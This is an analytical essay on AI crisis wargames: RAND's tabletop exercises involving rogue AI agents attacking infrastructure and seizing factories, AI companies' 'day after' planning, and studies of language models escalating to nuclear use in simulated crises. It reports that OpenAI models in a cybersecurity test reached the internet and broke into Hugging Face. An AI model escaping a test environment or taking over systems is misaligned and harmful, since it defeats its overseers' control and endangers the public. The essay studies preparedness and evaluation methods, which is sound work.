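Each crisis also marks a stage in the development of AI. For example, a company's claim to have built AGI is both an emergency for the president and a sign of how far the technology has come. RAND chose crises because it thinks AGI's effects are too uncertain for the government to deal with mainly in advance and expects US policy to develop in response to specific incidents.

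Notetakers record which judgements the players' decisions depended on, and which capabilities and playbooks (response plans written in advance) the players wished they had. RAND's analysts then compare the notes from several runs.

RAND writes the second turn before anyone plays, so a committee that orders a nationwide shutdown faces much the same second crisis as one that does nothing. These sessions are therefore closer to decision games than to wargames. A fixed second turn makes the runs easier to compare, but players don't find out whether their plans would have failed.

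### Robot Insurgency

RAND ran this scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In the first turn, an unknown attacker has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the control systems for water and power. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and intelligence reports describe similar attacks worldwide.

All four groups debated who was responsible, because each suspect called for a different response.

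| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | Place of China in it |
|---|---|---|
| The Chinese government | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Necessary partner |

If the committee mobilised against China around Taiwan, it could hardly expect Beijing's help against an AI loose in the world's networks. Players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was behind the attack, such as strengthening critical infrastructure's defences and isolating data centres the attacker might have reached.

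The players also wanted to switch off the dangerous machines, but didn't know which ones were dangerous or whether the government could switch them off. The government would need to know what was in use across the country and get help from the manufacturers, some of them foreign. Some players wanted physical switches inside the machines, in case the attacker had taken over the software. When they tried to decide which infrastructure to disconnect first, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors and found they needed more detail.

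A week later in game time, the committee learns that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through networks around the world and have begun taking control of factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals. At this point, every group wanted to attack the agents and cooperate with China, and wished a back channel to Beijing already existed. Ideas for the counterattack ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics.

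Two groups discussed what the public should do and couldn't agree. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

Smith and colleagues list the need to identify an attacker quickly first among their findings. The designers hid the attacker's identity for the whole first turn, which made this finding likely. The finding that possible responses conflict with each other is more informative, though the designers also wrote the courses of action that the players discussed. Officials can check some of the other findings without relying on the game, for example by asking whether anybody has a list of infrastructure to disconnect.

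How often players raised a point is a poor guide to its importance. Only one of the four groups pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the world's telecommunications, yet all four recommended responses that required large-scale coordination with companies and foreign governments, which would be very hard without working phones. The players also had no budget, so they could ask for backup systems for finance, food and health care without giving up anything else. Their requests therefore don't show which of these they would pay for.

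Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. In one run, 11 of the 12 players were analysts, nine of them junior. In another, all 11 players were officials. Both groups worried about who was behind the attack and how to shut systems down, so these concerns aren't peculiar to one profession. But both groups had read the same briefing, which may have prompted the concerns.

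RAND calls the results an "initial view". Smith and colleagues write that their list of capabilities isn't exhaustive, and that they would need many more runs before judging which policies are best. They plan to rerun the scenario with players who can identify the attacker quickly. That would test the capability better than asking players whether they want it, particularly if the second turn depended on what players did with the information.

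### Two moonshots, a virus and an economic crisis

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes another scenario involving China. US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, an American company announces that it has reached what it regards as AGI and asks the government for support.

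Across six runs, players agreed that the government needed its own means of checking such claims and a framework for working with the companies. They often favoured more investment and looser energy regulations. They disagreed about how valuable it would be to be first. Players who expected a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if officials had to bypass the usual procedures. Players more worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China.

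*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, somebody accidentally releases a virus designed by AI, which causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. They disagreed about whether AI had changed the biological threat fundamentally or only made it worse, and about whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people likely to misuse them. Better surveillance and early warning would be useful however these disputes were settled, and would also help against a natural pandemic.

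The newest report, *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026), draws on 26 games that RAND ran between April 2025 and May 2026. In nearly every one, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers. The report's main conclusion is that the disruption "could outpace every tool the government currently has to respond". The games began with AI causing profound economic disruption, so at most they show that the players didn't think unemployment insurance and similar programmes would cope with it, not that such disruption will happen.

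RAND has also run such exercises in Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. Ministers can put pressure on its developer, but only by admitting that they backed a dangerous product. In the second turn, a rival releases an equally capable model that anyone can download, and the ministers lose even that leverage.

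The European players lost time debating whether they faced a national crisis or an ordinary policing problem, and they wanted governments to agree on a threshold in advance. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of the risks, a concern similar to the one that led the Two Moonshots players to want independent checks. Every player in this game was a senior official, so it provides stronger evidence about governments than a run with nine junior analysts.

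### Why the dates matter little

RAND normally sets a crisis 12 to 18 months after the day of play and tells players to assume that technology and politics haven't changed much. The start date moves forward with every session, so the designers don't have to rebuild the game's setting when forecasts are pushed back, which can be necessary with the AI 2027 exercise.

Robot Insurgency was set sooner, in late 2025 or early 2026. That period has passed without AI agents seizing factories. A forecast of such an attack would have been wrong, but the exercise didn't make one. Its players discovered that they didn't know what to unplug, which is still worth acting on unless someone has since listed the systems to disconnect.

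The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked about a similar crisis in *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025). In response, 67 people made 327 forecasts of whether such an attack would disrupt critical infrastructure in any G20 country before July 1, 2026. The question closed that day, and its answer is now useful mainly for scoring the forecasters. Because the attack had to be attributed to a state, an attack by a rogue AI, or one that nobody could trace, would have counted as a "no" regardless of how many people it killed. The question therefore left out the uncertainty about who was behind an attack, which occupied the Robot Insurgency players for their first turn.

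Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025), in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, accept that nobody knows the timeline of AI-enabled cyberattacks, but want policymakers to establish in advance how they will make decisions about them. This is sound advice for anything a government can do quickly and cheaply, but dates matter more for slow projects. A country that needs six years to install backup controls in its power plants has to know whether it is likely to have that long, and the exercise can't be used to predict that.

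The results also go out of date, because a session in 2025 tests the officials, laws and computer systems of that year. A good score would be weak evidence of readiness in 2028 if half the experts had left by then.

### What the committee never has to face

The crisis has already begun when the game starts, so the players can't prevent it, although some groups discuss afterwards how they might have. Nobody plays China, the AI company or the AI. Members of RAND's committee can refuse one another, but unlike Green's role-players they never face the other side, so no player acting as a Chinese official can reject their plan to cooperate with Beijing.

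Two Moonshots also leaves out takeoff, since it ends with a company's claim to have built AGI, which is about where takeoff would begin. The players' argument over the value of being first is largely about how fast AI would improve after that point. The exercise can usefully reveal that officials disagree about this, but neither side has to face the consequences of being wrong. Players of the AI 2027 exercise at least have to keep making decisions as the AI improves.

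The format also suits crises that are obvious when they begin. The Principals Committee will meet after twenty-six deaths in Los Angeles. It might have no reason to meet about a company whose AI does slightly more of its research each month, until the AI is doing nearly all of it. If takeoff happened like that, US policy wouldn't develop through crises as RAND expects, and the emergency meeting that officials had rehearsed would happen too late or not at all.

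### The companies prepare for the aftermath

AI companies are also rehearsing for a catastrophe, with more focus on what will happen to them afterwards. On October 9, Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through such scenarios. They expect the catastrophe to be a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, internet access, or even power and water. It might begin with AI agents breaking out of a company's internal tests, or with a person misusing a model already on the market.

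The planners assume that Democrats would then move fast to shut down AI but would run into difficulties. Many members of Congress don't understand the technology, and a sudden halt to building data centres could damage the economy. And people have already downloaded powerful models that a government can't take back.

Much of the companies' planning concerns Congress. Curi writes that executives know regulation can't pass now, but they want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after the first catastrophe, so they are trying to educate members before it happens.

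OpenAI told Axios that its teams discuss a range of scenarios, which are "not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment. But according to Curi, many top AI researchers and executives do think a major incident is inevitable, and many insiders expect one within six to 12 months, which would be between April and October 2027. Nobody can score this forecast properly, because it has no probability or definition of a major incident.

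A company that makes a dangerous product ought to plan for an accident, but it also has a stake in the laws that follow. RAND's players had no such stake when they asked for shutdown switches. The two interests may sometimes coincide, since Curi reports that a proposal to require a "kill switch" on advanced AI has some support in the industry. Outsiders can't tell how the companies' own rehearsals treat such questions. RAND publishes its scenarios and describes its players, but Curi's account doesn't describe any of the companies' sessions.

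### Thirty years of "day after" exercises

Five days after the Axios story, Lawson (2026) argued in *The Day After 2* that American cyber policy had followed the same script for thirty years. In this script, catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and Washington will act only afterward unless fear of the scenario persuades it to act sooner. Journalists then treat the scenario as evidence of the threat, reasoning that such serious people wouldn't worry about nothing.

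For example, an executive could imagine an attack, a team could rehearse it, and a reporter could write that the company is rehearsing it. Readers might then conclude that an attack is likely, although nobody has learned anything new about attackers. Detail can also make a scenario seem more probable, as Tversky and Kahneman found with forecasters. Two of the four groups in the Robot Insurgency sessions worried about public panic, which fits part of Lawson's account.

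Lawson traces the name to *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched. President Reagan wrote in his diary that it had helped change his views. In the early 1990s RAND turned "the day after" into a planning method. Its 1996 study, *The Day After... in Cyberspace II*, described a hypothetical Middle East crisis in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Lawson points out that the United States is now at war with Iran, and that cyberattacks have so far been Iran's least effective response.

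RAND used the method for nuclear proliferation before applying it to computer networks, according to its *Strategic Information Warfare*. The players included senior security officials and people from the telecommunications industry. RAND hoped the exercises would help build a "sustainable national consensus" on strategy. This supports Lawson's view that such exercises serve to persuade as well as prepare, though RAND was open about wanting to persuade.

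The Iranian example is weaker support. RAND's scenario wasn't a prediction, and preparing for it wasn't necessarily a mistake just because it didn't come true. American companies and agencies have also had thirty years to improve their defences. But the weakness of Iran's cyberattacks doesn't prove that the exercises worked, either.

Lawson's list of later examples is varied. It includes the films *Cybergeddon* and *American Blackout*, and Cyber ShockWave, a televised simulation of a crisis meeting. It also includes Eligible Receiver, a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team broke into real military networks. That exercise produced evidence of actual weaknesses, which a film or a discussion can't provide.

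Executives who worry about agents escaping from a test also have evidence from outside the exercises. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) relays reports that OpenAI noticed only after somebody had alerted the FBI, and that the models did in hours what would have taken a human hacker weeks. The incident is much weaker evidence for the rest of the scenario, in which agents shut off a city's water or take over factories.

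### When an unlikely crisis is worth rehearsing

Lawson grants that political scientists have made wargaming more systematic, and he thinks contingency planning is important even when nobody knows what will happen. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) similarly argues that national security leaders must be ready to adapt their plans whether or not they expect AI to advance quickly.

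The argument depends on what the preparation costs. Suppose a crisis would cause damage D, and some preparation would prevent a share r of it. If the preparation costs C for a year and the chance of the crisis that year is p, it pays for itself on average when

p × r × D > C

A $20,000 exercise that would reduce the damage from a $10 billion crisis by 0.1 percent, or $10 million, is worth holding even if the chance of the crisis is only 1 in 500. Backup systems that cost $500 million a year and would prevent half the damage are worth buying only if the chance is above 1 in 10.

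Defenders of rehearsals are therefore right that an event needn't be likely to be worth an afternoon's rehearsal. But players usually ask afterwards for measures that would take far more time and resources than another afternoon, and they can't learn from the exercise how likely the event is. They need a forecast for that, or evidence from incidents such as the one at Hugging Face. Lawson's objection is strongest when somebody uses the exercise to judge that likelihood.

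Estimates of the damage would help too. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the US government has for years required insurers to put a price on hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same for the most severe AI risks. An insurer has to name a sum, which other people can dispute, rather than simply report that capabilities would be insufficient.

### Has an exercise changed anything?

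Eligible Receiver is among the clearest cases of a rehearsal leading to action. The Pentagon set up a joint task force to defend its networks in 1998, the year after the exercise, though a series of real break-ins in early 1998 also contributed to the decision.

AI crisis exercises have led to at least one published plan. In June 2024, US officials, AI companies and security firms held their first joint simulation of a cyberattack involving a critical AI system. Participants told reporters that such an attack would need a different playbook from an ordinary hack, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency used this simulation and a second one to develop a playbook, which it published in January 2025. The playbook explains how companies and agencies can share information about attacks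 on AI systems, but following it is voluntary.

Further research has drawn on the Day After AGI exercises. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) uses observations from five RAND tabletop exercises, along with interviews and published studies, to suggest how businesses and civil society could reduce the risks of AI. There doesn't seem to be public evidence that any of the exercises has changed a government's plan, budget or rules, but officials may have made changes without announcing them, since plans for a national emergency are often secret.

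*Red Kraken* describes a game that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, held on July 21, 2026. Members of Congress also played in this one, with a bipartisan group from two House committees defending American transport networks against Chinese cyberattacks during a crisis over Taiwan. An AI agent played China. Each side spread tokens over ten targets and won a target by having three more tokens on it than the other side.

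China disrupted ports for three to five days in the first move, then turned to the logistics software that the Americans had left exposed. The rules made an outcome like this almost certain. Suppose each side had 30 tokens and the Americans put three on every target. China, choosing its targets in response, could put six on each of five targets and win them all. If the Americans concentrated their tokens, they would leave other targets even weaker. The game illustrates why it is hard to defend everything, but it doesn't show how long an attack would disrupt a real port.

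After the game, its organisers recommended that Congress renew a law on sharing information about cyber threats, extend grants for state and local cybersecurity, pay for more games with AI agents, and work with "nonpartisan think tanks like CSIS". They also backed a funding bill that a member had introduced in June, before the game. The advice may be good, but it is also what Lawson would expect from an exercise that also serves as marketing.

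Such exercises would be easier to judge if their organisers checked what happened afterwards. RAND, for example, could ask the officials who played Robot Insurgency in 2025 whether anyone has since opened a back channel to Beijing or written the list of infrastructure to disconnect.

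## Games played by language models

A language model can take any part in a wargame that requires only reading and writing. It can act as the president, decide the results of the players' actions, or read the transcript and count how often someone proposed sanctions. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) estimate that designers can run hundreds of games this way in hours, while human players would need months to play a few dozen. Both work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the US government.

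Language models also make better-controlled experiments possible. Suppose a designer wants to know whether a government responds differently when it isn't sure who stole an AI model. Two groups of people will differ in experience, mood and who talks most, and a single group that plays both versions will remember the first. A language model can start each run with no memory of the last, so the designer can change one sentence of the briefing and keep everything else the same.

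### How Snow Globe runs a game

In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, built a system called Snow Globe to play wargames in ordinary prose. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) describes the original version, in which AI, people or both can carry out each stage of a game.

A designer running the theft game on a system like this would first write the scenario and a short description of each player, such as a cautious president or a chief executive who distrusts the government. The program sends a model the president's description, the story so far and a request for a decision. The model replies with a plan, and the program collects the other players' plans in the same way. It then passes all the plans to a model acting as facilitator, which writes a paragraph about what happened. This paragraph becomes part of the story, and the next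 turn begins. After the last turn, the designer can ask a model questions about the transcript.

*Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025), written by staff of In-Q-Tel and the CIA, reports that most earlier automated wargames limited players to a fixed set of actions. Snow Globe accepts any move a player can describe, and can introduce events that nobody planned. Language models tend to invent plausible details, which the team calls "hallucination with purpose" because this is useful in a game about fictional countries, though it is a fault when someone wants facts.

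The choice of model affects how the game is played. In the team's tests, Mistral 7B, a small model, often drifted towards diplomatic negotiation, even when its assigned character would not have negotiated. The larger GPT-3.5 did so less. Someone who simulated a thousand crises with Mistral 7B might therefore have mistaken the model's tendency for evidence that crises usually end in talks.

In April 2025 the team held a game in which six people each worked with an AI assistant, choosing from characters such as a pacifist, an aggressor and a tactician. Three-quarters of the respondents said afterwards that their assistant had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered. This was probably three of four people, since three-quarters of six isn't a whole number. All the respondents also agreed that their assistant "seemed accurate", which measures their trust in it rather than its accuracy.

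### Nuclear crises between models

The best-known games between language models are about nuclear war. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play each other as leaders of two fictional powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total and covered seven scenarios, including a test of an alliance and a threat to a regime's survival.

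Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides chose at the same time, and a program used the two actions to calculate how much territory changed hands. A side won outright if its territorial advantage reached five points.

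At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. The exception was a game between two copies of GPT-5.2, in which neither side went beyond nuclear posturing in 40 turns. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action that a rule simulating accidents raised to the maximum. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) gives the same percentage for threats, which understates the result.

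No model chose one of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing. Payne calls this "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may have made models unable to give in. A simpler explanation is the game's rules, under which the side that takes the more escalatory action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A concession therefore loses territory unless the opponent concedes at least as much. The models saw the territorial balance as they played and could have worked this out.

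The briefings also encouraged escalation. They made one side the aggressor, and in one scenario that side's briefing included the line "this opportunity may not come again". Claude repeated these words when it explained why it was threatening a strategic nuclear attack. The briefings described one of the two leaders as erratic, prone to dramatic gestures and "dangerously high" in risk tolerance. GPT-5.2 later described its opponent in almost the same terms, and Payne presents this as a perceptive judgement that "emerged organically".

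Payne answers the charge of priming by noting that every model played both leaders and kept its own style in either role. This is a good answer to the claim that the briefing explains everything. The choice of model mattered too. Under the same rules in the alliance scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack, while the two copies of GPT-5.2 did not use a weapon.

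Deadlines seemed to matter as well. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of its eight games with one. Its record against Claude was 0–3 without a deadline and 3–0 with one. Payne concludes that a model that looks restrained in one setting may not be in another, so safety tests should vary the time pressure. The advice is sensible, but the deadlines came with different stories and stakes, so we can't tell from these games how much of the change the deadlines caused.

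### What changed when Red had a goal

League and Dawson expected the same escalation when they put two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, into a border crisis. In the first version, the countries held nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. The designers then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the countries again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, the designers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

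League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the goals a game sets rather than from the models' dispositions. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie had blamed the models' training text, which contains much more about deterrence and coercion than about backing down. An earlier study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, from 2024, gives some support to explanations based on training. According to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, every model in the study escalated in some form. The most escalatory and unpredictable model was the only one not trained on human feedback.

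League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they acknowledge that so few runs can't settle the matter. Unlike Payne's players, theirs wrote their own moves and, in the first two versions, set their own goals. The third version suggests that models can resort to nuclear weapons even without a list of moves that includes them, but it doesn't show how such a list would affect players who set their own goals.

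A proposed experiment would run one scenario a few hundred times with one fixed version of one model. The briefing would set a goal in some runs but not in others, and within each group some players would choose moves from a list while others wrote their own. If nuclear use rose whenever the briefing set a goal, with or without a list, the goal would be the likely cause. A human game on this scale would cost too much to run.

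Such an experiment would explain why models escalate in wargames, but it wouldn't show how often governments do. League and Dawson compare a biased model to a scale with a butcher's thumb on it. Weighing a steak a hundred times on that scale gives a precise but wrong answer, and so does running one such model a thousand times. As with Ugaki's game of Midway, repeated runs only show how the game behaves. It is also hard to say which of their versions is more realistic. Real governments often want to settle a dispute on their own terms, so a crisis in which nobody has a fixed goal isn't a neutral baseline.

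### Models playing the companies that made them

A 2026 simulation applies the method to the race between AI companies. Claude plays Anthropic, GPT plays OpenAI, Gemini plays Google DeepMind, and DeepSeek's chat model plays DeepSeek. Each turn represents a year, in which every company takes up to two of seven actions, such as buying computing power, lobbying its government or damaging a rival's influence. The companies choose at the same time and can send one another short messages.

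The designers ran dozens of games, each three turns long. When they introduced a breakthrough in alignment research, the companies became more open. When they had the American and Chinese governments take more control of AI, the companies concentrated on gathering resources. Runs in which the companies exchanged messages ended with higher scores for general prosperity. The designers don't draw conclusions about the long run from three-year games, and they haven't yet done a statistical analysis.

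The players' behavior depended heavily on the scoring. They bought computing power and invested when the score gave more weight to resources, but sent more honest messages and showed more restraint when it gave more weight to a rating of how well each company had behaved. This fits League and Dawson's suspicion that a game's goals drive its results. The simulation also can't show whether real companies would hold back, because its designers decide how much the score rewards restraint.

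The designers noticed some patterns that Gruetzemacher and colleagues had reported from Intelligence Rising, including a division into national blocs. But the simulation ties each company's values to its government's, so the blocs were partly built in. The companies always tell the truth about their actions, which rules out the broken safety promises of Intelligence Rising.

Having each model play the company that made it adds little realism. Claude was trained on what Anthropic publishes, but it has no special information about what Anthropic's board would do if a rival were about to overtake the company.

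### A model as umpire

In the company simulation, a panel of three models (Claude, GPT and Gemini) checks the players' moves, judges their behaviour and decides how the two countries' values change. Three of the four players are closely related to a model on the panel, which could favour a style of play that the judges share. Older judges also made arithmetic mistakes when checking whether a company could afford its plans. The mistakes stopped with newer models, but it is safer to have an ordinary program do such sums, as Payne did with territory.

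A program can't resolve a move that nobody foresaw, such as a president asking the thieves' government to delete its copy of a model. Someone has to judge what would follow. Using a language model for this has a big advantage over using a human facilitator, because the designer can send it the same moves a hundred times, see how much the rulings vary, and repeat the test with models from other companies. Few sponsors could afford to test human facilitators this way. If one model's rulings give China a decisive lead from the theft in 90 cases out of 100 and another's do so in 20, the game's outcome depends on which model judges the moves.

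Agreement between the models would be harder to interpret, because they learn from much of the same text and may share its mistakes. Wargamers have long dealt with biased umpires, and *Thumb on the scale* (2026) proposes using their practices to improve AI judges in general.

### How model players differ from people

Several studies have put models and people in the same situation. One of them, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), compared 107 national security experts with models that simulated teams of players in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and, according to Payne's summary of the study, were very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. The models of early 2024 are now several generations old, so current models may instead be less aggressive than experts.

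A newer comparison, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), uses a simple race between two AI companies, with ordinary participants instead of experts. In each round, models choose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development moves a company forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and earns more right away, but it raises the chance that the winner will lose everything. The leader at the end receives a prize of 100, which companies share if they tie.

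The race lasts nine rounds on average. If both companies always choose unsafe development, and this carries a 10 percent risk of losing everything, each can expect

(9 × 2 + 50) × 0.9 ≈ 61

compared with 59 if both always choose safe development. If the risk is 90 percent, the expected payoff from unsafe development drops to about 7.

In the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 22 percent of the time, GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 83 percent. GPT-5.4-nano's rate was close to the human rate, but its games followed different patterns. Pham and colleagues found 11 common patterns of play, though about 13 percent of the games fitted none. All 11 occurred among the 340 people, while every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into two. A sponsor who replaces 60 people with 60 copies of one model therefore gets far fewer than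 60 points of view.

Pham and colleagues also checked whether a model understood the game. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but could work out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Its choices depended on the story used to present the rules. When the story was about technology companies, it never chose unsafe development at any level of risk, but in some other stories with identical rules it did so about a third of the time. Larger models would probably do much better on the test, but it is still worth copying because a model can keep producing sensible-looking moves when it no longer follows the state of the game.

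None of these studies compares the models' decisions with the outcome of a real dispute, as Green did with his role-players. Running models on Green's own conflicts wouldn't be a fair test, since the outcomes are in published papers that the models may have been trained on. A researcher would need to use ongoing disputes and record the models' decisions before the real parties made theirs.

### ChatGPT as Russia

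In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute tested ChatGPT 4.0 as the enemy in a wargame. The model played Russia, and 15 defence attachés and senior officers from 12 countries played NATO. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports that the game's crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform, under naval escort, in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard.

When Norway tried to board the platform, ChatGPT, playing Russia, blocked the way with armed coast guard ships, banned exports of Arctic oil, protested to the United Nations and released staged video of the boarding. Some attachés wanted to keep pressing, while others feared a defeat in public opinion. ChatGPT also made factual mistakes. It cited a treaty to justify a "Scientific Safety Zone", but the Latvian attaché pointed out that the treaty doesn't provide for such zones. It also offered Poland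 better terms on gas shipments that Russia doesn't make.

Four experts on Russia reviewed the game. They and the attachés found the moves coherent and much of the pressure recognisable, but thought this Russia was too rational. It never made a nuclear threat or a disproportionate gesture, and its government worked without friction or corruption. Wolfe attributes the caution partly to the institute's instructions, which included a penalty for escalation.

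Across these games, the models' behaviour tended to follow what the designers had rewarded or asked for.

| Game | What the designers set | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | The more escalatory side gains territory | Used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games |
| League and Dawson, first two versions | No goal | Found ways out |
| League and Dawson, third version | Red must settle the dispute on its terms | Used nuclear weapons |
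| Wolfe | A penalty for escalation | Applied steady pressure without nuclear threats |

The games also used different models and scenarios, so the table doesn't prove that the instructions caused the differences, but it is a good reason to read a game's instructions before its results.

The Arctic game had no human team playing Russia, so it can't show whether ChatGPT was better or worse than the usual method. An earlier exercise at the same institute came closer to such a test. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes how a committee of people and a committee played by GPT-4 managed a simulated crisis in the Taiwan Strait at the same time.

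### A safety case before policy

*Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the use of language models in open-ended wargames and called for research on their safety. Two of its contributors, Mark Riedl and Glenn Matlin, argued in 2026 that no such game should inform policy without an auditable safety case. This is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, set out so that outsiders can check each step.

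For the theft game, a sponsor could start with the faults other designers have found. The case might include tests of whether the models keep track of the game, and runs with reworded briefings, different goals and models from several companies. It should also state what the results are for, because listing possible Chinese responses requires much less evidence than telling a minister that sanctions work in 70 percent of cases.

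Riedl and Matlin's demand for a safety case is reasonable for claims about what would probably happen, and human wargames need something similar. They have many of the same faults, yet nobody demands a safety case from them. League and Dawson think AI should be judged against human play, not perfection. If only models needed a safety case, officials might rely instead on a single afternoon's game with a biased facilitator and believe they were being more careful. But a chart of 3,000 automated runs looks like a scientific result, which statistics from a human game seldom do, and an official can't easily see that one sentence in the briefing determined the chart's shape.

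Panda and Reddie object on different grounds. They argue in War on the Rocks that treating games between models as wargames is a "category error", because wargaming is a method for studying how people think. League and Dawson agree that such games are better evidence about models than about how people would fight, but reply that governments will increasingly make decisions with AI advice, which makes a model's behaviour in a crisis worth studying for its own sake. If a ministry plans to use a certain model as an adviser, games with that model are direct evidence of the advice the ministry may get.

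The same argument applies to the role of the AI in a game about takeoff. When Steven Adler played a powerful AI in the AI 2027 exercise, he had to imagine what it would do. A language model is at least a real AI system, though a current model's choices may be a poor guide to those of a more capable one with different training.

### Ideas that people can check

These games are easiest to justify when nobody has to trust the model. If a model playing China suggests a response to sanctions that the sponsor hadn't thought of, a trade lawyer can judge whether the response would work, regardless of how often the model would suggest it. In the Arctic game, for example, the Latvian attaché corrected a false treaty claim, but the claim had already made the players debate how NATO would answer a legal argument that sounded plausible to the public.

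CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* argues that cheaper games would let more people take part and bring a wider range of ideas into foreign policy. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, similarly argues that AI's main value is in helping people think differently about escalation. Cheaper games could well draw in people who are never invited to the Pentagon's games. But if these people all use the same model to play the enemy, they may get the same few ideas, as the narrow play in Pham and colleagues' race suggests.

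Models can also look for flaws in a plan. A sponsor could give the government's response plan to a model playing the thief and ask it to make the plan fail, then repeat this with several models and hundreds of openings. One convincing failure is enough to justify changing the plan. If the models find none, that is only weak evidence that the plan is sound, since they may all have missed the same flaw.

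Defense One (2025) similarly argues that using AI in a game is relatively safe when people can cross-check the results, and most dangerous when designers are building a new game about a problem they don't understand well. Nearly every game about AI takeoff is of the second kind.

### Whether cheap runs beat an essay

Quick runs with language models strengthen one argument for games over essays, which is that a game can be replayed in more versions than an essayist could write. When a forecast date moves later, a sponsor needs to know whether the old lessons still hold from a later start. Comparing two start dates with human players would take about 120 hours and could still miss a large difference, whereas models could play each start hundreds of times in a day. The sponsor could also vary the size of the American lead, the speed of AI progress or the party in the White House, and find out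 which of these changes the ending.

A sponsor who ran such a game hundreds of times would learn how often a model writes that the government takes over the company, which may differ from how often a real government would do so. If one model plays every part and acts as facilitator, the results are close to hundreds of drafts of an essay by a single author. A copy of the same model is a poor source of the unexpected moves for which Schelling valued games. Using several models helps only to the extent that they differ.

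The models may also have read *AI 2027*, which has been online since April 2025 and which many people have summarised and criticised. In a set of Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A newer model playing a game about stolen weights might similarly repeat the essay's plot, and 500 runs that ended the same way would then look like independent support for it. A designer could test for this by adapting League and Dawson's approach to historical cases. The designer would change the story a little more in each set of runs, for example by making the thief a criminal gang and then an ally, and see whether the models still steer it towards a race with China.

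A game without human players also lacks what Perla and McGrady valued most, the experience of having to decide. For an official, reading a summary of 500 automated runs is much like reading an essay. The runs could still help to choose which version of a game officials should play. For example, if the ending changes only when the president learns of the theft a week late, officials should play that version.
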